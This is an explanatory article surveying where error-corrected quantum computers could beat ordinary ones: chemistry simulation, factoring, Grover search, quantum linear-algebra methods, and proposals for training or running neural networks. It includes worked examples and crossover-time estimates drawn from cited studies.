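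Ordinary computers can often avoid storing all the amplitudes. Density functional theory, for example, works with the density of electrons at each point instead of their full quantum state, and is accurate enough for much of chemistry. *From Promise to Practice* (Holzmann, 2026) points out that the exponential advantage usually claimed for quantum computers in chemistry is over full configuration interaction, an exact method that is too slow for most industrial problems. Companies use density functional theory or simpler models instead. Holzmann sees the best opportunity in strongly correlated materials, where the electrons affect each other so much that the usual approximations fail. These materials include high-temperature superconductors and some metal catalysts. A better catalyst for making ammonia could be valuable, since the present process uses an estimated 1–2% of the world's energy.

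Chemists usually want to know a molecule's ground state, the state with the lowest energy. A quantum computer can find the ground state's energy by a method called phase estimation, but it needs a starting state that resembles the ground state. If the starting state has a 1% probability of giving the ground state, the computer needs about 100 attempts. In the worst cases, finding a good starting state is too hard even for a quantum computer.

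Eisert and Preskill therefore think an advantage is more plausible in simulating dynamics, the way a system changes when it is far from equilibrium. Ordinary approximations work less well there, because the particles' states quickly become too interdependent to describe separately. According to *The vast world of quantum advantage* (2025), a quantum computer can also efficiently cool a system to a local minimum, a state whose energy no small change would lower. An ordinary computer cannot do so in general, unless it can efficiently solve every problem that a quantum computer can.

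### Factoring

RSA, a widely used encryption system, depends on two large prime numbers being hard to recover from their product. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor discovered a quantum algorithm that recovers them quickly by finding the length of a repeating pattern.

To factor 15, for example, the computer can start with a smaller number such as 7 and divide its successive powers by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13, 1, 7, 4, 13, 1 and so on, with a period of 4. The remainder halfway through the period is 4, and the numbers just below and above it, 3 and 5, are the factors of 15. For larger numbers, the last step is to find the factor each neighbour shares with the number being factored. Some starting numbers fail, and the computer then tries another.

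When the number has hundreds of digits, the period is far too long to find by listing remainders. A quantum computer calculates the remainders for a superposition of many exponents. Measuring one remainder leaves only the exponents that produce it, which are spaced one period apart. The computer then applies the quantum Fourier transform, because measuring the exponents directly would return just one of them and reveal nothing about the spacing. The transform makes amplitudes add up at frequencies that match the spacing and cancel at the others. With 16 exponents and a period of 4, the final measurement can return only 0, 4, 8 or 12. An ordinary computer can usually work out the period from a few such results.

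The best ordinary method for large numbers, the general number field sieve, takes roughly

exp(1.92 × (ln N)^⅓ × (ln ln N)^⅔)

steps to factor N. According to Kammerlander and colleagues, the largest number that anyone has publicly factored with it has 829 bits and took about 2,700 core-years, a core-year being a year's work for one processor core. By the formula, a 2,048-bit number, a common size for RSA keys, would take about 200 billion times as long. The work in Shor's algorithm grows roughly as the cube of the number of bits if it uses simple multiplication circuits, so the same increase makes it only about 15 times as long.

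Shor's algorithm is provably fast, but nobody has proved that an ordinary computer cannot factor just as quickly. The evidence that it cannot is that mathematicians have looked for a way for decades without finding one. Shor's method also breaks elliptic-curve encryption, another common system, where its advantage over the best known ordinary methods is even larger. The best general attack by an ordinary computer on a 256-bit key takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. The practical value of code-breaking will shrink as users move to encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

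### Searching without a pattern

Suppose one of N possible answers is right and the only way to find it is to test them. An ordinary computer needs about N/2 tests on average. A quantum computer running Grover's algorithm, which Lov Grover published in 1996, needs about (π/4)√N. For a million answers, that is about 785 tests instead of 500,000.

Each round of the algorithm has two steps. First, the test reverses the sign of the right answer's amplitude. Then a second operation replaces every amplitude a with 2m − a, where m is the average amplitude. With four possible answers, every amplitude starts at 1/2. Reversing one gives 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and −1/2, with an average of 1/4. The second step turns the wrong answers' amplitudes into 2 × 1/4 − 1/2 = 0 and the right one's into 2 × 1/4 + 1/2 = 1, so a single test is enough to find the answer with certainty.

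With N possible answers, each round of Grover's method at first adds about 2/√N to the right answer's amplitude, so the number of rounds grows with √N. The computer has to stop at the right time, because further rounds reduce the amplitude again. Theorists have proved that no quantum algorithm can find the answer with substantially fewer tests if it can only test candidate answers. Versions of Grover's method can speed up many kinds of optimisation and random sampling, so it has more potential uses than Shor's algorithm.

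### When a quadratic speedup pays off

*Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025), the report of a workshop held under a US government programme, says quantum operations are unlikely ever to be faster than ordinary ones. A quantum computer can therefore solve a problem faster only by using fewer operations, and with a quadratic speedup the saving is small unless the problem is very large.

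Suppose an ordinary machine makes R evaluations a second and one quantum evaluation takes t seconds. Ignoring constant factors, a search through N answers takes N/R seconds on the ordinary machine and √N × t seconds on the quantum one. The two are equal when √N = R × t, so the crossover comes after a running time of

√N × t = R × t².

Suppose t is one millisecond. If R is 10¹⁰, which might represent one chip, the crossover comes after 10¹⁰ × (10⁻³)² = 10⁴ seconds, or about three hours. If R is 10¹⁴, which might represent a cluster of 10,000 such chips, it comes after 10⁸ seconds, or about three years.

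The ordinary computer is faster for any search smaller than the crossover, the size at which both machines take the same time. Beyond the crossover, the quantum computer's advantage grows slowly. A quantum search that runs ten times as long as the crossover time is only ten times as fast as the ordinary one.

Ordinary computers also gain more than quantum computers from working in parallel. Dividing a search among 100 ordinary chips makes it 100 times as fast. If 100 quantum computers each search a hundredth of the answers, each needs a tenth as many steps, so the search is only 10 times as fast.

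### Estimates for realistic machines

Babbush, McClean and colleagues (2020) estimated these running times in *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage*, assuming an early error-corrected computer with superconducting qubits. They work at Google, which builds such machines. They counted Toffoli gates to measure the work, a logic operation that reversible computers also use. Error correction makes each gate take about 170 microseconds, while an ordinary chip completes a comparable operation in less than a nanosecond.

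An evaluation with only 100 Toffoli gates, simpler than almost any useful one, would take 17 milliseconds. They assumed that one ordinary processor core could do the same work in 33 nanoseconds. The crossover would then come after

0.017² / (33 × 10⁻⁹) ≈ 8,800 seconds,

or 2.4 hours. Against 3,000 cores it would take about a year. That comparison is reasonable because the quantum computer would probably need thousands of ordinary cores for its error correction.

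Their more realistic example is simulated annealing, an optimisation method that makes random changes and gradually becomes stricter about which ones it accepts. For a problem with 512 variables, a quantum step takes 440 milliseconds and an ordinary one 7 nanoseconds. The known speedup is quadratic, but Babbush and colleagues also calculated how long the crossover would take with a larger one:

| Speedup | Against 1 core | 1,000 times faster | A million times faster |
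|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 320 days | 880 years | 880,000 years |
| Cubic | 58 minutes | 1.3 days | 40 days |
| Quartic | 2.9 minutes | 29 minutes | 4.9 hours |

The crossover time for a quadratic speedup is proportional to the square of the gate time, so gates 100 times as fast would reduce a crossover time of 880 years to 32 days. But the ordinary computer could also use more cores, which would increase the crossover time.

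Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023), in *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, assumed better quantum hardware than any in prospect. Their machine has 10,000 logical qubits, takes 10 microseconds for a logical operation and can connect any qubit directly to any other. It still completes only 10,500 16-bit multiplications a second. They compared it with a single ordinary chip as large as NVIDIA's A100, the predecessor of the H100. If engineers designed such a chip for one task, it could complete 5.5 × 10¹⁴ of these operations a second. Even if each evaluation consisted of a single multiplication, the crossover would come after

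5.5 × 10¹⁴ / 10,500² ≈ 5 × 10⁶ seconds,

or about two months. To finish within 10⁶ seconds, or 12 days, each evaluation could use at most 68 operations on single bits, too few for a useful problem. A cubic speedup would allow 45,800 16-bit multiplications per evaluation, and a quartic one 2.8 million.

Hoefler and colleagues also compared how quickly the machines could read data. If each qubit read one bit per operation, the quantum computer would read 1 gigabit a second, while the A100 reads 10,000 gigabits a second. Loading a terabyte would take more than two hours instead of about a second. They conclude that quantum computers suit problems that need a lot of computation on little data, and that Grover's algorithm will not speed up database searches. They expect no advantage from current quantum algorithms in weather and climate simulation, or from Grover's algorithm in drug design. Troyer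 and Hoefler worked for Microsoft, which is also developing quantum computers, so neither pessimistic study came from a group that had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion.

### What later work has changed

Ordinary chips have become faster since these studies. NVIDIA's Rubin performs about 13 times as many 16-bit operations a second as the A100, which delays the crossover against a single general-purpose chip by the same factor.

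The most favourable later result for quantum optimisation comes from *Threshold for Fault-tolerant Quantum Advantage with the Quantum Approximate Optimization Algorithm* (2025), by Omanakuttan, He and colleagues at the bank JPMorganChase. They studied random 8-SAT problems, each a long list of conditions on true-or-false variables. A condition names eight variables and holds if at least one of them has the required value. With n variables, the running time of the best ordinary program they tested grows as 2^(0.176n). Their quantum method first uses interference to favour answers that meet more of the conditions, then amplifies the right ones as Grover's algorithm does. By their formula, its running time grows as about 2^(0.044n), a roughly quartic speedup.

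They calculate that a quantum computer with 74 million physical qubits would match the speed of a classical computer on problems with 179 variables, which would take both 15 hours. The classical computer would have 46 processor cores, which together use as much power as the quantum computer's error-correction processors. With more optimistic assumptions about hardware and error correction, a quantum computer with 8.9 million qubits would match a supercomputer with 725,760 cores at about three hours.

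Earlier studies of such problems were more negative partly because they assumed that the ordinary computing needed for error correction would cost about 100 times as much. The new estimate depends partly on a numerical fit, and random 8-SAT is a test problem with no direct commercial use. Omanakuttan and colleagues also cite earlier research that found no speedup for structured problems, even when it ignored the computing needed for error correction. Their result agrees with the finding of Babbush and colleagues that a quartic speedup can be practical, but it does little to make Grover's algorithm practical on its own.

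More recent assessments of quadratic speedups remain negative. *Quantum-Accelerated Self-Consistent Field* (2026), which applies Grover's algorithm to chemistry, reports that a modest error-corrected machine is unlikely to gain much from it, though better error correction could change that. *Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining* (2026) finds that ordinary hardware is faster and cheaper for mining, even though mining is a search with no known pattern and should suit Grover's algorithm well.

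### Where useful advantage is established

Code-breaking is the clearest case, since a large enough quantum computer running Shor's algorithm would break keys that people use. Simulation is the second clearest. Babbush, King and colleagues (2025) report in *The Grand Challenge of Quantum Applications* that outside these two fields, researchers have struggled to connect large quantum speedups to practical problems. They could list only 15 groups of problems for which researchers can generate practically unlimited hard examples and a quantum computer offers a greater than quadratic speedup on typical ones. More than half of these groups come from number theory.

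A quantum speedup for chemistry is less certain than is often assumed. Kammerlander and colleagues, who include researchers from Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and several universities, sort problems by whether they have concrete examples that should be hard for ordinary computers. They say ground-state energies, the main hope for chemistry, still lack such examples. The only simulation problem they list as having them is the out-of-time-order correlator, which measures how a small disturbance spreads through a quantum system.

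Google computed correlators of this kind in 2025 with 103 qubits, in a case that Eisert and Preskill call arguably hard for ordinary computers. Similar claims have often failed. Soon after IBM and D-Wave announced results, other groups challenged them using fairly standard methods on ordinary computers. Other groups also reproduced a 2025 result from the quantum computing company Quantinuum. Quantum computers have beaten ordinary ones since 2019 at sampling the output of random circuits, but nobody can check the samples efficiently, and they have few uses.

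Today's machines can run fewer than 10,000 two-qubit operations before errors overwhelm the result, and most useful applications will need far more. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) predicts that the first practical advantages will require between a million and a billion operations, and that broad use in chemistry, materials science and code-breaking will require between a billion and a trillion.

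Eisert and Preskill expect scientists to benefit before industry does. They think Grover's speedup may become valuable, but probably not for many decades. The potential demand for simulation is large. They cite an estimate that one US Department of Energy computing centre spends over 30% of its processor time on density functional theory, over 18% on the forces inside atomic nuclei and 2.6% on other quantum chemistry. Ordinary methods already do much of that work well, so a quantum computer would take over only the calculations where those methods fail.

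## Could a quantum computer train large AI models?

In theory, a quantum computer could carry out many steps of neural-network training at once, and the time needed would barely grow with the size of the network. But the method works only if almost all the network's weights are zero and the training is unusually stable. Even then, the user could read out only a few of the trained weights. In *A Realistic End-to-End Runtime Crossover Estimation for Quantum-Enhanced Training*, Wolf, Sakhnenko and colleagues (2026) estimate that a quantum computer would become faster than ordinary training at about 10²¹ weights, after more than three trillion years of computation.

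### Solving linear equations with a quantum state

Most proposals to speed up machine learning with an error-corrected quantum computer build on a method for solving linear equations. These equations have the form Ax = b, where A is an N × N table (or matrix) of known numbers, b is a list of N known numbers and x is a list of N unknowns. An ordinary computer needs at least N steps just to write down the answer. *Quantum algorithm for linear systems of equations* (Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd, 2008) describes an algorithm, known as HHL, that avoids writing it down. HHL stores b and x as the amplitudes of a quantum state, so a list of a trillion numbers needs only 40 qubits.

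HHL relies on the eigenvectors of A, which are the lists that A simply multiplies by a constant, called the eigenvalue. Any b is a sum of eigenvectors, so solving the equations means dividing each eigenvector's share of b by its eigenvalue. The quantum computer does this in four steps:

1. It prepares a state whose amplitudes are the numbers in b.
2. It simulates a quantum system that changes according to A. Phase estimation then writes the eigenvalue of each eigenvector into some extra qubits.
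3. It rotates one more qubit, the flag, so that the flag's amplitude for 1 is proportional to one divided by the eigenvalue.
4. It reverses step 2 to clear the extra qubits, then measures the flag. If the result is 1, the remaining qubits hold the solution. Otherwise it has to start again.

Suppose b contains two eigenvectors in equal parts, with eigenvalues 1 and ½. After step 3, the amplitude for measuring the flag as 1 is ½ for the first eigenvector and 1 for the second. The chance of measuring 1 is therefore ½ × ¼ + ½ × 1 = 5/8. After that result, the eigenvectors' amplitudes are in the ratio 1 to 2, which matches the solution.

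The result is a quantum state. Measuring it returns one random position in the list x, not the list itself, and positions with large entries are more likely to come up. A user can estimate an overall property of the solution by running the algorithm many times. *Quantum algorithms* (2015), a survey of the field, gives the example of checking whether two sets of equations have the same solution.

The running time of HHL grows roughly as

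log(N) × s² × κ² / ε.

Here s is the largest number of nonzero entries in any row of A, and a matrix with a small s is called sparse. The condition number κ is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, and ε is the error allowed in the final state. One factor of κ arises because phase estimation takes longer to measure small eigenvalues accurately. The other arises because the flag may give 1 with a probability of only 1/κ², in which case a version of Grover's method needs about κ repetitions.

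The conjugate gradient method, a good method for ordinary computers, takes about N × s × √κ × ln(1/ε) steps if all the eigenvalues are positive. For a trillion equations with s = 10, κ = 100 and ε = 0.01, ignoring constant factors, HHL needs about 4 × 10⁹ steps and the conjugate gradient method needs about 4.6 × 10¹⁴, or about 100,000 times as many. If κ is 10,000, the advantage shrinks to a factor of about 100. Babbush and colleagues expected a gate on an early error-corrected machine to take more than 100,000 times as long as an ordinary chip's operation, so even in the first case the two methods would take roughly the same time.

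A later paper, *Quantum algorithm for systems of linear equations with exponentially improved dependence on precision* (Childs, Kothari and Somma, 2015), reduced the running time's dependence on the error ε from 1/ε to a power of log(1/ε). Preparing an accurate state therefore takes less computation, but estimating a property of the solution from random measurements still takes more runs as the required accuracy rises.

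HHL's advantage is probably real for some equations. Harrow and colleagues showed how to turn any quantum computation into a sparse set of linear equations, so a method for ordinary computers that matched HHL on all such equations could simulate any quantum computer efficiently. But these equations are very artificial, so the result is little evidence that HHL has an advantage on the ones that arise in machine learning.

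### Loading the data and reading the answer

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Quantum Machine Learning Algorithms*, an essay that Nature Physics published as *Read the fine print* (2015), lists four conditions that HHL has to meet to be exponentially faster:

1. The computer must be able to load b into a quantum state quickly.
2. It must be able to simulate the system described by A quickly, which usually means that A is sparse and that the computer can look up its nonzero entries fast.
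3. The condition number must be small.
4. The user must be satisfied with limited statistical information about x.

Loading is a problem because a quantum computer that reads N numbers one at a time takes N steps before it starts solving the equations. The usual proposed remedy is quantum random access memory (QRAM), which would hold ordinary numbers and let the computer read many of them at once in superposition. Engineers have not built one at a useful scale. Aaronson adds that it would have to be passive, with no separate processor for each stored number, because an ordinary machine with that many processors could solve the equations in about (log N)² steps.

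Readout is just as difficult. To recover a full list of d amplitudes with error ε, the user needs at least about d/ε² copies of the state, and each copy takes a new run because measurement destroys it. For a trillion weights and an error of 1%, that is 10¹⁶ runs. Even at a microsecond each, the runs would take about 300 years.

Some problems avoid both difficulties. Aaronson knew of one application that researchers had worked out from start to finish, calculating how objects scatter electromagnetic waves. The quantum computer can calculate the entries of A and b from the object's shape, so it has little data to load, and the user needs only a few properties of the answer. But the researchers could not rule out that an ordinary algorithm would do as well on the same restricted problem.

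### Ordinary algorithms that use the same shortcuts

Aaronson also discusses a 2013 quantum algorithm for sorting data into two groups, which shows how such an ordinary algorithm might work. Its main step estimates the inner product of two lists, u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …, which measures how similar they are. Suppose the squares of the entries in each list add up to 1. An ordinary computer can pick a position i with probability uᵢ² and calculate vᵢ/uᵢ. The average result is

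u₁² × (v₁/u₁) + u₂² × (v₂/u₂) + … = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …,

which is the inner product. The results vary by about 1 at most, so 10,000 samples give a typical error of 0.01, however long the lists are.

The computer must pick positions with these probabilities quickly. It can do so with the data structure that a QRAM would use to prepare a quantum state, which stores partial sums of the squared entries. The computer scientist Ewin Tang used this fact in *A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems* (2018). Recommendation systems predict what a customer will like from a large table of customers and products, and researchers had considered them one of the best candidates for an exponential quantum speedup. Tang's algorithm runs on an ordinary computer and is only polynomially slower than the quantum one. Researchers call finding such an algorithm dequantisation.

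*Sampling-based sublinear low-rank matrix arithmetic framework for dequantizing quantum machine learning* (Chia, Gilyén and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to most quantum machine learning algorithms based on linear algebra. These include algorithms for clustering, several kinds of regression and principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns in data. The extended method approximates the product of large matrices from a random sample of rows, choosing rows with large entries more often. The number of rows needed depends on the desired accuracy, not on the size of the matrix. The method works well if the matrix is close to low-rank, meaning that a few patterns explain most of it, as a few kinds of taste might explain most purchases.

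Dequantisation has not removed every quantum advantage. It does not cover the sparse equations HHL was designed for, or data that come directly from a quantum system. The ordinary algorithms can also be very slow. In the general method of Chia and colleagues, reducing the error tenfold can multiply the running time by a million.

*The Quartic Gap Between Quantum and Dequantized Algorithms for Linear Algebra* (Chakrabarti, Herman and colleagues, 2026) measures how large the remaining advantage can be. A quantum computer needs about ρ queries (requests for stored data), where ρ² is roughly the number of important patterns in the matrix. The best dequantised algorithms need about ρ⁴, and Chakrabarti and colleagues proved that in the worst case no such algorithm can do much better. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol found the central proof, which the researchers rewrote and checked.

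This is a quartic speedup, which Babbush and colleagues considered large enough to be practical. But the proof excludes the steps needed to load the data into memory. The difficult matrices are about ρ² by ρ², so each contains about ρ⁴ numbers. An ordinary computer can therefore solve the problem by reading the whole matrix once, and filling the QRAM would take about as many steps. The quantum computer would be faster overall only if it reused the stored matrix many times.

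In practice, the comparison with conventional algorithms may matter most. Kerenidis (2026), in *Scalable Quantum Machine Learning*, observes that dequantised algorithms seem to be slower than the best algorithms that work directly on the full matrix. Kerenidis, who co-invented the quantum recommendation algorithm and also works for a quantum software company, concludes that quantum linear algebra may still have an advantage. He cites a recent proof of an advantage in classification, using a method called quantum oracle sketching, but accepts that showing an advantage in practice will require large, fast, error-corrected machines and efficient QRAM.

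### Training as one large set of equations

HHL for sparse equations has survived dequantisation, so it is a natural starting point for a quantum training method. Liu, Liu and colleagues proposed one in *Towards provably efficient quantum algorithms for large-scale machine-learning models* (2023), which Nature Communications published in 2024.

Networks usually learn by gradient descent. At each step, the computer calculates the gradient, which is how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss. The new weights are generally not a linear function of the old ones, so HHL cannot calculate them directly. Liu and colleagues write the update as a polynomial and make it linear by treating each power of the weights as a new variable, a method called Carleman linearisation.

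For example, suppose a network has a single weight u, and each training step replaces it with

0.9u + 0.1u².

Squaring this expression gives the new value of u²:

0.81u² + 0.18u³ + 0.01u⁴.

If we treat u, u², u³ and u⁴ as four separate variables, both updates are linear. But u³ and u⁴ need updates too, and those contain still higher powers. The list never ends, so the method has to cut it off somewhere. If u starts at 0.5, ten exact steps bring it to 0.267. The linear version gives 0.237 if it keeps only u and u², and 0.258 if it also keeps u³.

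A network with many weights also needs a variable for every product of two weights, every product of three, and so on. A billion weights with products of up to three make about 10²⁷ variables. The method then writes an equation for each variable at each training step and solves them all together, so the solution covers all of training. For 100 steps that is about 10²⁹ equations, but 97 qubits can hold the solution, not counting the qubits needed for working space.

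Liu and colleagues prove that the running time can grow in proportion to the number of training steps, and only as a power of the logarithm of the number of weights. They also argue that dequantisation is unlikely to work here, because an ordinary method that solved all equations of this type could simulate any quantum computer. Their proof requires the network to meet two conditions.

**Sparsity.** Almost all the weights must be zero at the start and end, or loading and readout would take too long. Each weight's update must also depend on only a few other weights. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest training a network normally at first, then pruning it (removing most of its weights) before continuing on the quantum computer.

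**Stable dynamics.** Cutting off the higher powers adds a small error at every step. If each step also shrinks the existing error by 10%, the total never exceeds ten times the error added in one step, but if each step increases it by 10%, an early error grows almost 14,000-fold over 100 steps. Errors are guaranteed to shrink only if the loss curves upwards in every direction, like the inside of a bowl, and the training steps are small. The losses of real networks usually also have flat and downward-curving directions. If there are few enough of these, the method can still work for a limited number of steps, but its running time grows with the square of that number.

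Liu and colleagues tested the second requirement on ordinary computers, using image-recognition networks. In a network with 7 million weights, they kept the largest 10% and continued training. Their estimate of the error fell at first, then grew exponentially. They therefore propose reading out and reloading the weights every 100 steps, although this reduced the network's accuracy each time. For a network with 103 million weights, they measured only the curvature at the start, which was mostly upwards. The tests support the claim that training can be stable for a while, but they do not measure how long a quantum computer would take.

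### Estimates of the crossover

Wolf and colleagues calculated that time for a similar image-recognition network and 100 training steps. They made three comparisons, each counting more of the work than the last. The table gives the results for a network with only 100 nonzero weights, whatever its size, which they call a highly optimistic assumption.

| Comparison | Quantum method | Ordinary method | Weights at the crossover | Time at the crossover |
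|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver alone | Solves the linear equations once | Solves the same equations | about 10³ | about 10⁹ seconds (30 years) |
| With loading and readout | Loads, solves and measures about 10¹⁰ times | Solves the same equations | about 10⁶ | about 10¹⁹ seconds (300 billion years) |
| Full training | Also needs an ordinary computer to calculate the gradient | Gradient descent | about 10²¹ | over 10²⁰ seconds (3 trillion years) |

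The quantum solver looks good in the first row partly because the comparison is with an inefficient method for ordinary computers. For a network with d weights, the linear equations have about d³ variables, and an ordinary computer has to handle all of them. Nobody would train a network that way on an ordinary computer, because gradient descent needs only the d weights.

Readout causes the large increase in the second row. With r nonzero weights and an error of ε, the method needs about r³/ε² copies of the solution. For 100 weights and an error of 1%, that is

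100³ / 0.01² = 10¹⁰ runs.

Each run also takes longer when there are more nonzero weights, so the total time grows as r⁵. With ten times as many nonzero weights, the quantum computer would take 100,000 times as long.

To set up the equations, an ordinary computer first has to calculate the gradient, which takes work proportional to the number of weights. The quantum method needs this calculation once every 100 training steps, while gradient descent needs it at every step, so the quantum method can never be more than about 100 times faster, however large the network is. Doing more steps at a time would raise that limit, but it would also make the equations harder to solve and give the errors longer to grow.

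Gradient descent returns all the updated weights, while the quantum method returns only 100 numbers for a network with 10²¹ weights. Wolf and colleagues also let the number of nonzero weights grow with the network. If it grows only as the logarithm of the network's size, the crossovers favour the quantum computer more than those in the table, because fewer than 100 weights are nonzero. For the quantum method to keep its advantage in the solver and readout, the number of nonzero weights must grow more slowly than the fifth root of the number of weights, which is about 250 for a trillion weights. If a tenth of the weights remain, as in the tests by Liu and colleagues, the quantum method never gains an advantage once readout is included.

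### Which assumptions help each side

Several of the assumptions favour the quantum computer:

- The ordinary computer performs only 10⁹ FLOP per second, about a millionth of an H100's peak speed.
- The most expensive type of quantum gate takes 10 nanoseconds. Babbush and colleagues assumed 170 microseconds for a comparable gate.
- Magic states, the specially prepared qubits that these gates use up, are free and always available.
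- Looking up an entry in the equations costs only one such gate.
- The training is always stable, and no run fails.

Replacing the slow ordinary computer with a single H100 at full speed would move the crossover to about 10²⁷ weights. The time would change little, because it depends mainly on the quantum computer.

Other assumptions put the quantum computer at a disadvantage. Most importantly, Wolf and colleagues use an older solver whose running time grows as κ²/ε², because they found no detailed estimate of the resources a better one would need on error-corrected hardware. The running time of the solver that Liu and colleagues had in mind grows roughly as κ × log(1/ε). The estimate also assumes that one quantum computer does all the runs in sequence, and it ignores the time the ordinary computer spends waiting for its memory.

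The better solver would make a large difference. The condition number for 100 steps is at most 202, so with an error of 1% the relevant factor falls from

202² / 0.01² ≈ 4 × 10⁸ to 202 × ln(100) ≈ 930,

or by a factor of about 440,000 if the constant factors are the same. Applying this to the formulas of Wolf and colleagues, and then adding other improvements, gives the following times for 100 training steps on a network with a trillion weights:

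| Assumption | Time |
|---|---|
| Original estimate | 4 trillion years |
| Better solver | 8 million years |
| Readout also needs only r/ε² runs, or a million | 800 years |
| A million quantum computers also share the runs | 7 hours |

The runs are independent, so sharing them is possible in principle. But gradient descent needs about 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP for these 100 steps. At 30% of its peak speed, the Colossus 2 data centre could do them in about 0.4 seconds, ignoring delays between its chips. Even with all these improvements, the quantum method would be tens of thousands of times slower, and would still change only 100 weights.

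### What would reverse the result

Faster quantum hardware alone would not be enough, because calculating the gradient limits the gain to a factor of about 100. To remove that limit, the quantum computer would need a short rule for generating the equations itself. Wolf and colleagues suggest that such a rule might exist if each weight affected only its neighbours, or if the network had many symmetries or shared weights. They know of no such rule for ordinary dense networks. Pruning doesn't provide one either, because a computer may still have to read the remaining weights one by one.

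Readout would also have to take much less time or become unnecessary. A later stage of the computation might use the quantum state directly, or the user might need only a few numbers, as in the scattering problem. These shortcuts would help more with scientific calculations than with training language models, because a working language model needs nearly all its weights.

### Running a transformer on a quantum computer

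Researchers have also proposed quantum algorithms for running a trained transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Most of a transformer's computation is matrix multiplication, so these proposals use techniques related to HHL. Readout is less of an obstacle than in training because a language model has to produce only one token at a time. It often picks that token at random according to a list of probabilities, much as measuring a quantum state gives a random outcome.

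Loading a language model's weights remains a problem because they are dense and follow no simple formula. Hoefler and colleagues estimated that a quantum computer could read data at 1 gigabit per second. At that rate, reading the 500 GB of weights in Kimi K2.6 once would take 4,000 seconds, while a rack of NVIDIA chips does it in 0.9 milliseconds. With a large QRAM, the quantum computer could avoid reading every weight, but it would still have to run the model again for each token. Transformers also contain nonlinear steps between the multiplications. Quantum gates act linearly on amplitudes, so the algorithm has to approximate those steps, which takes extra computation.

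A more modest approach replaces some layers of an ordinary network with small quantum circuits. Kerenidis reports that researchers have used one family of these circuits in transformers for images, among other applications, and have tested it on hardware with up to 32 qubits. Ordinary computers can efficiently simulate the simplest form of these circuits. *Hybrid Quantum Neural Networks* (Monbroussou, Periyasamy and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at the quantum software company Terra Quantum, acknowledges that recent benchmarks have not shown gains from such combined networks at scale.

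## Where else could quantum computers help machine learning?

Quantum computers could most plausibly help AI by supplying accurate data about molecules and materials for ordinary AI systems to learn from. Researchers have also trained small quantum circuits in much the same way as neural networks, but large circuits are extremely hard to train, and ordinary computers can simulate many of those that are easier to train. In 2026 theorists proved that a small quantum computer could find patterns in a huge dataset with exponentially less memory than an ordinary computer. It would still have to read the data one sample at a time, which could take decades.

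### Circuits trained like neural networks

A variational quantum circuit is a sequence of quantum gates with adjustable settings that work like a neural network's weights. Each setting is typically the angle by which a gate rotates a qubit. To make a prediction, the computer sets some angles from the input, such as the brightness of an image's pixels, then runs the circuit and measures a qubit. Each run returns a random 0 or 1, so the computer repeats it many times and averages the results to get its answer. An ordinary computer compares this answer with the correct one and adjusts the other angles to reduce the loss.

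The simplest such circuit has one qubit, which starts as 0, and one rotation by an angle θ. If a result of 0 counts as +1 and a result of 1 as −1, the average is cos θ. To find out how the average depends on the angle, the computer can run the circuit at two shifted angles and take half the difference:

½ × [cos(θ + 90°) − cos(θ − 90°)] = −sin θ,

which is exactly the gradient. The same rule works for the standard rotations in larger circuits, but each angle needs its own pair of shifted settings. A circuit with a million angles would need two million settings for every training step. With 10,000 runs at each setting, enough to measure an average to within about 1%, that makes 2 × 10¹⁰ runs. At 10 microseconds per run, one training step would take more than two days. An ordinary network calculates its whole gradient with only about twice the work of a prediction.

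### Why the gradients vanish

Large circuits have a worse problem, which a simple example shows. Suppose n qubits all start as 0, each has its own rotation, and the circuit's answer is the probability that every qubit returns 0. This probability is

cos²(θ₁/2) × cos²(θ₂/2) × … × cos²(θₙ/2).

If the starting angles are random, each factor is ½ on average, so the average probability is 1/2ⁿ. For 50 qubits that is about 10⁻¹⁵. Getting the result even once would take about 10¹⁵ runs, or 36 years at a microsecond per run. Changing one angle usually alters the probability by a similarly small amount, so the computer cannot determine which way to adjust it. Researchers call this a barren plateau because the loss looks flat in every direction.

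In this example, measuring each qubit separately and adding up the results solves the problem. But that does not help in deep circuits, where many layers of gates link the qubits together. A deep circuit with random angles spreads its state over all 2ⁿ amplitudes, and the average result for any single qubit typically differs from zero by only about 1/√(2ⁿ). For 50 qubits the difference is about 3 × 10⁻⁸, and detecting it takes about 10¹⁵ runs. Each additional qubit doubles that number, so hardware twice as fast could handle only one more qubit in the same time.

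The easy solution also makes the quantum computer unnecessary, because once the qubits are separate, an ordinary computer can calculate each one's average with a single cosine. *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning* (Tomašev, McClean and Bausch, 2026), a review by researchers at Google, describes the same problem in more useful circuits. Designers can avoid barren plateaus by using few layers or building in symmetries, but this keeps the state within a small part of the possible states, and an ordinary computer can often keep track of that part.

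Quantum convolutional networks repeatedly combine neighbouring qubits and discard some of them. Their gradients shrink no faster than polynomially as the number of qubits grows, so they should be relatively easy to train. But Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2026 result that ordinary computers can effectively simulate these networks, given a suitable set of measurements of the input data. A quantum computer might then be needed to make those measurements, but not to run the network.

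In 2025 a group that included Google researchers found an exception to this trade-off, a family of circuits that quantum computers can train efficiently and that ordinary computers probably can't imitate. The circuits generate random strings of bits from a pattern they have learned. Tomašev and colleagues say the work is still far from practical use, since nobody knows whether any natural dataset contains such patterns.

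### Tests against ordinary models

In 2024 Joseph Bowles, Shahnawaz Ahmed and Maria Schuld, of the Canadian quantum computing company Xanadu, tested 12 popular quantum models on 160 small datasets. Standard non-quantum models did better overall, even without special tuning. The group also removed the gates that entangle the qubits, which link their states so that no qubit can be described separately. The quantum models often performed as well or better without these gates, which suggests that their successes had little to do with quantum effects. Because the group had to simulate the circuits on ordinary computers, the study provides little evidence about large circuits.

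Later work, including the 2026 review from Terra Quantum, has not reversed this finding. In reinforcement learning, Tomašev and colleagues report that hardware limits current quantum methods to toy problems, and that researchers have not addressed the overhead of loading information about the environment and reading out actions.

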